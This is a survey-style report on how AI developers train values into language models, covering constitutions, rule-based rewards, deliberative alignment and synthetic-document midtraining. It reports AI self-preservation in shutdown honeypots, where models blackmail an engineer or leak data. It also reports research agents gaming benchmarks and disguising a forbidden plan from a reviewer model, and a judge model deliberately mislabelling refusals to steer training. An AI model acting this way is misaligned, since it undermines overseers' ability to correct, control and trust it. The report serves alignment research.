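Human judgements of helpfulness made up 43 per cent of the comparisons used to train the reward model. The helpful model that wrote the critiques and rewrites had also been trained on human feedback. People wrote the worked examples for each task, and crowd workers made another 18,409 comparisons to test the results. Collecting 182,831 harmlessness comparisons from people would have cost about $1 million at the Llama 2 price.

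In those tests, the crowd workers found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels, and about as helpful. Part of the advantage came from a change in instructions, since the testers were told to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones and the workers who produced the older human labels were not. Collecting new human labels under the new instructions might have closed some of the gap.

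Too much training with this method also caused over-optimisation, in which the assistant responded harshly to harmful prompts or added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, and took far less time than relabelling would have.

### Propositions, rubrics and reasoning about rules

Asking only which response is better leaves the criteria largely to the judge. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) breaks the judgement into propositions that a grader model can mark true or false, such as whether a response criticises the user's request in judgemental language. A content policy defines the sensitive subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and criminal advice, and a behaviour policy states whether the model should comply, refuse firmly or refuse gently. For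 each of these three behaviours, a set of rules uses the propositions to rank a response as ideal, less good or unacceptable.

The developer turns the answers into a number and combines it with the score from a reward model trained for helpfulness, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes:

r_total = r_RM + Σ wᵢφᵢ

Here φᵢ is the grader's answer to proposition i, and wᵢ is the weight on that proposition. Suppose someone asks for help with a crime, and the reward model gives 2.0 to a reply that helps and 1.2 to a polite refusal. If disallowed content has a weight of −1.5, the totals become 0.5 and 1.2, so the refusal scores higher. A weight of −0.4 on judgemental language would lower the score of a scolding refusal from 1.2 to 0.8. The developer can change a policy by editing propositions and weights, without collecting new human comparisons.

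The grader still has to answer correctly. If a response needs twenty yes-or-no answers and the grader gets each right 95 per cent of the time, independently, it will get all twenty right only 36 per cent of the time. OpenAI found that the choice of grader mattered a great deal, and used a model fine-tuned only for helpfulness, which identified disallowed content more precisely.

Rubrics extend this idea to individual prompts. A person or a model writes a list of weighted criteria for one request, and a judge model marks the response against them. For a request to summarise a patient's file for a physiotherapist, the criteria might be that the summary describes the injury correctly (5 points), leaves out irrelevant psychiatric history (4 points) and flags anything a doctor should confirm (1 point). A summary that meets only the first and third criteria scores 6 out of 10, which becomes a reward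 of 0.6 in training. The rubric's writer can resolve a conflict between accuracy and privacy differently for each request, which a fixed order of principles doesn't allow. But when a model both writes and applies the rubric, it can misunderstand the principle at either step.

These methods use rules to shape the training data and rewards, but they don't necessarily teach the model the rules themselves. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in December 2024 for models that reason in writing before they answer, teaches the rules directly. The developer puts the relevant part of the safety policy in the prompt, and the model uses it to write its reasoning and an answer, so no person has to write either. A judge model that also has the policy filters out poor examples. The developer then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns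 to recall the rules and apply them unprompted. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers against the policy without seeing the reasoning, to avoid rewarding the model for reasoning that only looks good.

### Specifications as a source of data

Bai and colleagues chose the 2022 principles for convenience in their research and described the choice as ad hoc. Developers now write much longer specifications and generate training data from them. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's intentions for its models' values and behaviour, and say the document plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic published it on 21 January 2026 and lists several Claude models among its authors.

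Developers can use a specification at several points in training. They can divide it into sections and have a model invent situations that test each one, include a section in the prompt when a model writes or corrects a response, or give the specification to a judge model as the scoring standard. They can also have models write documents about the specification and train on those, which the next section covers. Each method can turn a few thousand words of human writing into millions of words of training data.

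Anthropic's constitution relies heavily on explaining values and the reasons for them, while OpenAI's Model Spec states more of its requirements as explicit rules. The difference matters less when both documents address a case directly. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models in a simulation where a company founder asks an AI agent to help hide a payment to himself from investors. OpenAI's document requires the model to refuse to facilitate illicit behaviour, and separately forbids it from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". Anthropic's requires the model to raise concerns or decline to continue. Under both, the model should refuse without secretly helping the founder or warning outsiders without authorisation. Models from several companies made both mistakes in the tests. Google has published no comparable specification for Gemini.

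An explicit rule gives a judge a fairly clear question, and people outside the company can check the answer. It works less well in situations its writers didn't foresee, where an explanation may still apply because a model given the reason for the rule can work out what it requires. Two judges may draw different conclusions from the same explanation, but model judges also interpret OpenAI's rules differently. Experiments that directly compare rules with explained values have mostly used documents in midtraining. Anthropic's fine-tuning experiments tested a related question, whether it helps to include reasons in the examples.

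### The agentic misalignment evaluation

In a 2025 study, Anthropic gave each model the role of an autonomous agent in fictional dilemmas, with a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In the best-known scenario, the agent reads a company's email and learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The agent can threaten to expose the affair or accept being shut down. Researchers call such a scenario a honeypot because it is designed to elicit bad behaviour.

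Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs in some versions of the test, according to Kutasov and colleagues. When models chose blackmail, they often recognised the ethical problem. One called its plan "an ethical gray area" and then argued that its goal of serving American interests justified the plan.

Anthropic concluded that its training had mostly failed to cover such behaviour, rather than accidentally rewarding it. Almost all the safety data for Claude 4 consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools to act with. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that, in an unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as a fictional AI might. In a test that supports this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although it still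 misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude.

### Reasons, actions and advice

The fine-tuning experiments measured the average misalignment rate across three honeypots: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 22 per cent.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered for the right action | 30 million | 15% |
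| Honeypots, with responses that give ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More honeypots of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the first attempt, the team had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test. A judge model kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. Training on these lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test only to 15 per cent, even though every example showed the right action in a very similar situation.

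The team then had the model write its responses with an added instruction in the prompt, for instance to work openly within established rules and leave final decisions to people, and removed the instruction before training. Deliberative alignment uses the same technique. The model had usually refused the unethical option even without the instruction, but now it also discussed its obligations. Training on the best version of this data cut the rate to about 3 per cent. The advantage remained when the team repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set, so it didn't come from having more examples.

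These results fit the argument that an action alone teaches a model little about which principle to follow. But the examples with reasons also came from a different prompt and described more careful behaviour, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of better responses. The model wrote its reasons in the visible reply, and the team had switched off the model's private reasoning for all these datasets.

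Training on scenarios so close to the test also makes the test a poor measure of whether the model has learned anything general. Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on this kind of data. Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots. Haiku 4.5 and every Claude model since have scored perfectly on the blackmail test, but Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of general learning because it was trained on similar scenarios.

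In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma instead of the model. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated systems act on more of the network without waiting for human approval, because attackers are exploiting the delay. The assistant declines to pick a threshold, points out that an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests a tiered system that keeps people in charge of the riskiest actions. It also tells the architect to involve the operations team and possibly regulators. The assistant has no tools and faces no threat of shutdown, yet 3 million tokens of such conversations reduced misalignment in the honeypots as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies did. They also produced the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

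Anthropic generated the advice data in six steps:

1. Split the constitution into smaller sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult, fairly high-stakes problem.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it, for example by removing details that a real user wouldn't mention.
5. Generate a response, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
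6. Have Claude reread the conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response to follow it as closely as possible.

Leaving out step 4 raised the misalignment rate to 2 per cent, within the margin of error, while leaving out step 6 raised it to 19 per cent, barely better than no training. The scenarios and the first draft therefore contributed little without the correction.

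People could write this much data themselves. Three million tokens is about 2.25 million words. At the earlier rate of 500 carefully written words an hour and $100 an hour, the writing would take 4,500 hours and cost $450,000. A developer could therefore test model-written advice against expert-written advice at a realistic scale. Kutasov and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

Making the training data slightly more varied also helped. The team took existing reinforcement-learning tasks about harmful requests, added descriptions of tools that the model didn't need, and varied the surrounding instructions. The model improved faster on the honeypots, even though the users' requests stayed the same. In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI also reduced misalignment.

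### Constitutions from four ethical systems

If the reasons in the data affect how far the training carries over, the ethical theory behind a constitution might matter too. *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four constitutions. One is based on judging actions by their consequences, one on following duties whatever the consequences, and one on virtues such as honesty and justice. The fourth, called Subordinate, describes an agent that takes its goals from human authority and obeys.

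The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained only for helpfulness, which gave unsafe answers to over 90 per cent of the prompts in a safety test. For each constitution, they fine-tuned this model on 500 helpful and 500 safety examples. A much larger model wrote the safety examples by criticising and revising harmful responses, as in Constitutional AI. They chose a larger model with little safety training so that its existing values would interfere less with those in the constitution.

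In the "broad" versions, the safety examples covered many kinds of harm. In the "narrow" versions, all 500 concerned either harassment or illegal acts, and the team removed any that overlapped with the category it planned to test. Narrow training still made the models much safer in general. Even in the weakest case, the Subordinate constitution with harassment examples, harmful responses fell by about 56 percentage points.

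Which constitution worked best depended on how well the training examples covered the test cases. With broad training, the virtue-based model was the safest and the Subordinate model the least safe. When all the examples concerned harassment, the consequentialist model was significantly safer than the others. On misinformation, the consequentialist, duty-based and virtue-based models were equally good after broad training, but the consequentialist model was worse than the other two after narrow training. A developer who chose a constitution by its results on familiar cases could therefore pick one that does worse on unfamiliar cases.

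Del Pinal and colleagues also asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements typical of the different ethical outlooks. Most models endorsed the views of their own constitution, even after narrow training on only harassment or illegal acts, so they evidently learned more from the examples than how to refuse. The Subordinate models followed the pattern less clearly, partly because the broad version hedged so much, and the original model already tended to agree with virtue ethics.

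This is encouraging evidence that a few hundred examples can teach a model an outlook, and it comes from university researchers with no model of their own to defend. But agreeing with a statement is easier than acting on it under pressure, and a small 2023 model may respond differently from a current one. Each constitution in the experiment also expressed a single coherent theory. A specification with twenty principles drawn from several traditions might not match any outlook the base model has already learned.

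### Automated researchers

People arrived at the advice data by trying many datasets and comparing the results. Anthropic has begun to automate that search too. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents look for ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers.

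The largest test so far, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten failures, including deception, privacy violations and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research, proposing training methods and sharing their results. Each method trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one processor.

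The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once. A method's result on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline), so going from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as one-half. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A separate program rejected models that had become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

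For all ten failures, the leading method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly worked in tests with Petri, a tool in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another through conversation. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. About 74 per cent of their methods used text the target model generated, and larger training sets did not raise the scores. This agrees with the finding from the advice data that a model can often produce better examples than its usual behaviour suggests.

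Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers covered, after an average of 6.4 hours. As the paper acknowledges, this isn't a direct comparison, since the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Agents were much cheaper per hour, at about $4 compared with $150 for a researcher.

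In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. It tried over 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best contained only around 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training.

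That is hundreds of times less data than Meta collected for Llama 2, but the early version had already received some training on alignment data. The agent also used the Petri audit to choose the winning dataset, so that dataset's score is probably too high. The audit covered ten known failures, whereas production training has to address all the others too.

The agents had clear targets because people had already built the benchmarks, and the developer's values enter through those benchmarks. A developer with twenty principles would need 80 to 120 benchmarks, assuming three to five for each principle plus one held back for each. People would need to decide what counts as the right answer on every benchmark. The agents could then search for training data, but a badly designed privacy benchmark would lead them to a model with the wrong idea of privacy.

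Chen and colleagues also confirmed cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, they imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to deceive the model that reviewed proposals. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent might hide its cheating better.

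### Errors that judges share with the models they train

A model judge is most useful when its mistakes differ from those of the model it is training. In one Anthropic experiment, the team selected honeypot transcripts with its usual reward model instead of a judge model with specific instructions, and the training worked even less well than the version that reached 15 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the reward model shared Claude's poor judgement about how to behave in those situations.

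Judges can also mislabel an example they understand. Lynch and colleagues gave model judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance, on ethical grounds. The judge only had to record whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no. But the judge's prompt also said that transcripts labelled non-compliant would be used to train future models not to behave that way.

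Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of its 90 attempts. The error rate fell to 16.7 per cent when the prompt said instead that the other label would discourage the behaviour. In some of its written reasoning, the model acknowledged the refusal and then argued against reporting it because of the effect on training. Other Claude models showed the same pattern, while models from other developers made far fewer errors. The transcripts involved refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so the experiment doesn't show that other companies' models are more reliable in general.

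A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7 per cent, but the model then gave no valid label in 75.6 per cent of cases. An explicit option to decline also helped, although several Claude models still sometimes gave the wrong label. Developers should keep the purpose of the labels out of the judge's prompt, define each label narrowly and let the judge abstain. The problem is most serious when a developer revises its values, because the judge may favour the behaviour that the revision is meant to remove.

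As with human raters, more votes from the same model judge won't correct a bias that affects every vote. Judges from different companies may share fewer errors, but many models learned from similar text, and some from each other's outputs.

Rewriting is similarly limited by what the model doing it understands with the principle in view. If the model thinks that removing a patient's name is enough to protect privacy, thousands of rewritten summaries will leave out the name and keep the address, and a judge based on the same model will probably approve them all. Within that limit, a model can still improve on its default behaviour. Sonnet 4 wrote the advice data that reduced its own misalignment rate from 22 to about 1 per cent. Evidently its judgement of a dilemma with the constitution in front of it was better than its default behaviour, and training made that judgement more habitual.

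### Evidence from the developers themselves

Most of these results come from companies reporting on their own methods. Anthropic researchers wrote or co-wrote the work on Constitutional AI, the advice data, the automated researchers and the mislabelling judges, and OpenAI researchers did the same for rule-based rewards and deliberative alignment. Lynch and colleagues show that such work can reflect badly on the company's own models, and Chen and colleagues have released their code. But outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude's training data. Kutasov and colleagues, who ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, say that other developers may get different results with different base models.

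The evaluation also becomes less informative over time. Both models in the fine-tuning experiments had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Later models' pretraining data may include discussion of it, so a perfect score could partly reflect recognition of the test.

A developer can check its model judge by having people label a sample of the cases it has judged. Estimating the judge's error rate on one principle to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, would take at most about 385 labels. Twenty principles would take 7,700 labels, or about $43,000 at the Llama 2 price. All 190 pairs of principles would take about 73,000 labels, or $410,000, which is less than a tenth of the 760,000 comparisons in the earlier estimate for training on every pair. The labellers would have to know the specification well, because a developer can't tell from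 ordinary raters' preferences whether the judge applies it correctly.

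## Teaching values through documents before fine-tuning

Demonstrations usually fit several values at once, and fine-tuning on them doesn't determine which one the model learns. Checking every response against the specification doesn't solve this, because a response can comply perfectly and still fit other principles. Some developers now try to teach the chosen values earlier, in midtraining. They have a model write synthetic documents about those values, such as articles, reports and stories, and train on these before any fine-tuning.

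Midtraining began as a way to improve capabilities. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes it as a bridge between general pretraining text and the specialised data that follows. Documents about values are meant to play a similar role by explaining a behaviour to the model before it sees examples.

### Two models and one set of cheese preferences

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with chats in which an assistant states its taste in cheese, for instance preferring cream cheese to Brie. The chats are consistent with an assistant that values affordable things, one that favours American things, or one that simply likes cream cheese.

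The team wrote two specifications, one attributing the preferences to affordability and the other to pro-American values. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about a different specification, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese chats. The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents and ordinary chats, but not the cheese chats, showed the values less strongly, so the cheese chats also contributed.

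Documents can give the reason for a whole class of examples once, which takes less work than recording it with every label. But each copy of the model in the cheese experiment had only one value to learn, so the documents did not have to explain what to do when two values conflict.

### Forty-one million tokens about one specification

The main experiment used a version of the agentic misalignment evaluation in which a company's email agent can leak confidential data or put an employee in danger to avoid being replaced. Li and colleagues wrote a specification about self-preservation and protecting one's goals. The specification explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

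The researchers trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on 41 million tokens of documents about this specification, then on demonstrations of the values in ordinary conversations. Each conversation was a single exchange, whereas the test involved tools, long emails and a threat that the model had to discover. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on demonstrations that included written reasoning, as in the first stage of deliberative alignment.

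| Training | Misalignment, Qwen2.5-32B | Misalignment, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Combining documents and demonstrations worked much better than using either alone. On both models, documents followed by demonstrations without written reasoning also did better than demonstrations with reasoning and no documents. This could help developers who want to check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, because training directly on reasoning may make it less reliable as evidence.

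The demonstrations were unlike the test, so the models had to generalise from conversation to action. But the specification was about the same failure that the test measures, so the experiment doesn't show that documents about twenty principles would improve behaviour equally on each.

Li and colleagues then varied the amount of fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples and kept the documents at 41 million tokens. Adding the documents improved results at every size. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as much fine-tuning data for a similar result. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as much when the demonstrations had no reasoning and a tenth when they did. At the largest sizes, Qwen3 fine-tuned on demonstrations with reasoning did about as well without the documents as with them, and both approaches came close to zero misalignment. Either documents reduce the data needed without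 improving the best achievable result, or the test was too easy to reveal a remaining difference. The reductions in data are approximate because this part of the experiment used only one random seed.

The documents are also data. If a demonstration averages 500 tokens (an assumption for illustration), 80,000 demonstrations contain 40 million tokens. Using one-fortieth as many demonstrations would leave 2,000 but add 41 million tokens of documents, so the total amount of text would stay about the same. The exchange is worthwhile if demonstrations are harder to produce than documents, for example because experts have to write or check them, or if the developer can reuse the documents with several sets of demonstrations.

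### Rules, reasons and subrules

The specification determines what the documents contain, so Li and colleagues used the method to compare different ways of writing a specification. They wrote three versions based on the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. They made the second and third versions equally long and generated the same number of training tokens from each of the three.

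Adding reasons and adding subrules both reduced misalignment in the email test. Reasons did more to prevent what the team calls policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5, the rate of policy misuse was 20 per cent with plain rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with reasons. On Qwen3, the rates were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

This is useful evidence for choosing between Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches to specifications. It favours explanations on policy misuse, but it also supports writing more detailed rules. A developer could do both, though Li's team, which included Anthropic staff and research fellows, did not test a version that combined reasons with subrules.

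### Anthropic's documents and stories

Anthropic has used similar training on its own models. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude misbehaved in the honeypots because it was acting like a fictional AI. If so, training it on different stories should change its behaviour even without demonstrations for those situations.

In one experiment, a pretrained model wrote 14 million tokens of fiction about AI systems that act in line with Anthropic's constitution. A base model trained on the stories and then on general chat data misbehaved significantly less in tests than one trained only on the chat data, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail or the other situations tested.

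For a larger collection, Claude listed about a hundred kinds of document and divided them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. Claude wrote several documents for each subtype, and a new instance of Claude then reviewed and rewrote every document. The instructions called for critical and neutral pieces as well as favourable ones, but prohibited any example of Claude violating the constitution. The most effective documents either resembled ordinary pretraining text, such as blog posts and academic papers, or discussed the constitution openly, as a student might in a report on their own country's constitution.

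A collection of over 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60 per cent to 25 per cent. With more emphasis on positive stories, the rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues found that the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. However, the smaller collections were not random samples of the larger ones, so differences in content may explain part of the trend.

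One set of about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) showed characters setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding it to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misaligned behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The team doesn't know whether the psychological content was responsible, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked as well.

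A model that still chooses blackmail in 19 per cent of runs needs more training. Training on the much smaller set of advice conversations led to a far lower rate, but on different tests and in a model that already had full post-training. Kutasov and colleagues present training on documents as one of several steps whose benefits add up.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether chats would work as well as documents. They had Claude write a user question for each document, then used a lightly rephrased version of the document as the answer. Models trained on the documents remembered more about the constitution and made up less than those trained on the chats, but were only slightly better on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns facts from documents throughout pretraining and mostly learns how to use those facts from chats. A chat that states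 unfamiliar facts about the constitution might therefore teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

A model might also memorise the constitution without acting on it. The models that remembered it best tended to do best on the open-ended questions and the blackmail test, which is some evidence against this. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap, so some of what the models learned seems to be about a character called Claude that they don't fully identify with.

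To test whether the effect of document training lasted, the team took four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on the documents, and gave them all reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm. Those three kept their advantage over the fourth and improved further. The reinforcement learning encouraged much the same behaviour as the documents, so this was a fairly easy test of the effect's durability.

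### How text about AI affects a base model

Kutasov and colleagues started with models whose pretraining data included much writing about AI. To control that writing too, a developer has to train models from scratch. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining. One model received the ordinary data, and another received data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two received the ordinary data plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents about AI systems. One model's documents showed these systems choosing the right action, and the other's showed them choosing the wrong one.

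The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to its own values. The team had generated thousands of documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
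|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about aligned AI helped about as much on questions they didn't cover as on questions they did, which is good evidence that the model had learned more than a set of answers. Adding these documents also helped more than filtering out discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues point out that the documents often show an AI system considering the wrong action and rejecting it, whereas a model trained on the filtered data has hardly encountered such choices.

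All four models then had the same post-training, on over 2 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model given documents about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one.

The documents also worked when added late, which matters because pretraining each model took about 20,000 hours of processor time. In one variant, the team added 500 million tokens of documents in the last 1 per cent of base-model training. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model that had ten times as many synthetic tokens spread throughout training. Documents about aligned AI lowered average scores on seven tests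 of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and these models were too small for a more realistic test. The post-training included no reinforcement learning, and its safety data was mostly about dangerous requests and toxic language. Little in it could therefore have overridden what the documents taught about the risks the questions covered.

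### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

OpenAI tried the same documents on a more capable model. Its researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, and made three versions. They trained one on about 340 million tokens of the documents about aligned AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and the third on neither. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach all three to reason about mathematics, coding and similar tasks. They left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

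On the two-choice questions, the models trained on aligned documents ranked first, those trained on neither kind of document second, and those trained on misaligned documents last, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions.

The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on five of seven chat-based tests, including compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec and a test of deception based on real ChatGPT conversations. The model trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare, and the model trained on aligned documents did better only on the blackmail test. Both models did at least as well as the one trained without these documents on every chat test, and substantially better on the blackmail and welfare tests.

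The agentic tests included covert rule-breaking and coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The three models' average results across these tests did not differ significantly. The model trained on aligned documents had the best result of the three on the test for falsifying logs and the worst on the test that involved verifying a long document.

OpenAI's experiment is the strongest evidence against relying on documents alone, because it comes from another laboratory and uses a more capable model and more realistic tests. It also tested documents about badly behaved AI, a control that Anthropic's constitution experiments lacked. Kutasov and colleagues only compared models trained on documents with a model trained on none, so they couldn't separate the effect of good examples from that of more text about AI and ethics. In OpenAI's experiment, even the documents about badly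 behaved AI reduced blackmail. OpenAI suggests that documents about either good or bad behaviour may draw the model's attention to alignment failures and make better behaviour easier to learn. The earlier finding that a model trained on misaligned documents could end up better than one trained without them supports this explanation.

OpenAI's test has limits too. It used one collection of fictional scenarios, did not try documents that explain a specification, and did not mix other text into the training data. According to the research on midtraining as a bridge, keeping some pretraining data in the mixture works much better than switching entirely to specialised data, although that finding concerns capabilities. OpenAI also acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that some apparent improvements might come from models recognising that they are being tested.

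Most importantly, none of OpenAI's models was later trained on demonstrations of the chosen values. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, documents alone also did much less than documents and demonstrations together. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that developers shouldn't expect documents to replace fine-tuning.

Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on both documents and chat demonstrations. The demonstrations improved results on all four of the paper's safety tests. Documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the effect of the demonstrations. But for many weeks the team got no benefit from documents, and it often made the model much less capable. It had more success starting from a pretrained checkpoint than from one with chat training.

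Some of Google DeepMind's early models could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. The team suspects that short lists of traits were part of the cause, because they led to documents that forced a trait into every situation. Its best source document also explained how to weigh traits against each other and when not to follow them. Similarly, chat examples about asking for clarification were each reasonable, but together they taught a model that asking is always appropriate, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" A developer writing documents about twenty principles would therefore need to include cases where each one is outweighed or does not apply.

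### A larger model and Anthropic's constitution

Desiree Cho and colleagues trained copies of a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents about Anthropic's constitution, according to the University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety*. Their 394-million-token collection contains two versions of the same documents, one with passages of explicit reasoning (258 million tokens) and one without (137 million). Each model trained on only one version, while a control model trained on more ordinary pretraining text instead.

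The team tested the models after midtraining, after chat fine-tuning, and again after further training on school mathematics. Models trained on constitutional documents chose blackmail less often than the control at every stage, by 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points. They also gave better answers to AI safety questions throughout, including questions unlike the documents, and showed no measurable loss of general ability. Including the reasoning passages or changing the order of the documents made little lasting difference.

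The benefit was less durable when the model had to resist pressure within a conversation. Immediately after midtraining, models trained on the documents were better at keeping to their values when a user pushed back, resolving conflicts between values, and behaving the same way whether or not the prompt said someone was monitoring them. Chat fine-tuning removed all three advantages. The documents limited blackmail, but chat fine-tuning made every model more likely to choose it.

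Cho's team used far less post-training than a commercial developer would. They also didn't train a comparison model on the same material through chats, so the study can't show that midtraining was the best time to teach it.

### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared documents with chats as training data. They chose compassion for animals because ordinary safety training includes little about it, which makes changes easier to attribute to their data. Their roughly 2,500 documents described institutions getting better results when they considered animal welfare, and linked such concern to being a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant, but never told the model to care about animals.

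The team trained one copy of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on these documents and another on a similar number of compassionate answers to questions about animals. They then fine-tuned both on unrelated instructions. The table gives each model's score on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare.

| Unrelated examples afterwards | Score after documents | Score after chats |
|---|---|---|
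| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

After training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the documents no longer had a measurable advantage over the chats. However, in a separate comparison, models trained on documents about animals showed more compassion towards people than models trained on documents about urban density, although the documents never mentioned people. This difference survived further fine-tuning.

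The initial gap of 36 points is also hard to interpret. The documents contained 5.12 million relevant tokens, about 27 times as many as the 0.19 million in the chat answers. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote the documents and judged the test responses, so some of the high scores could reflect a shared style. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge the difference in tokens and say that nobody has yet checked the judge against human experts.

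### Why some effects last

These studies differ in too many ways for a single cause to explain all their results, but comparing them rules out some simple explanations.

| Study | Document tokens | Later training | Result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 41 million | Demonstrations of the same values | Large improvement in an email agent |
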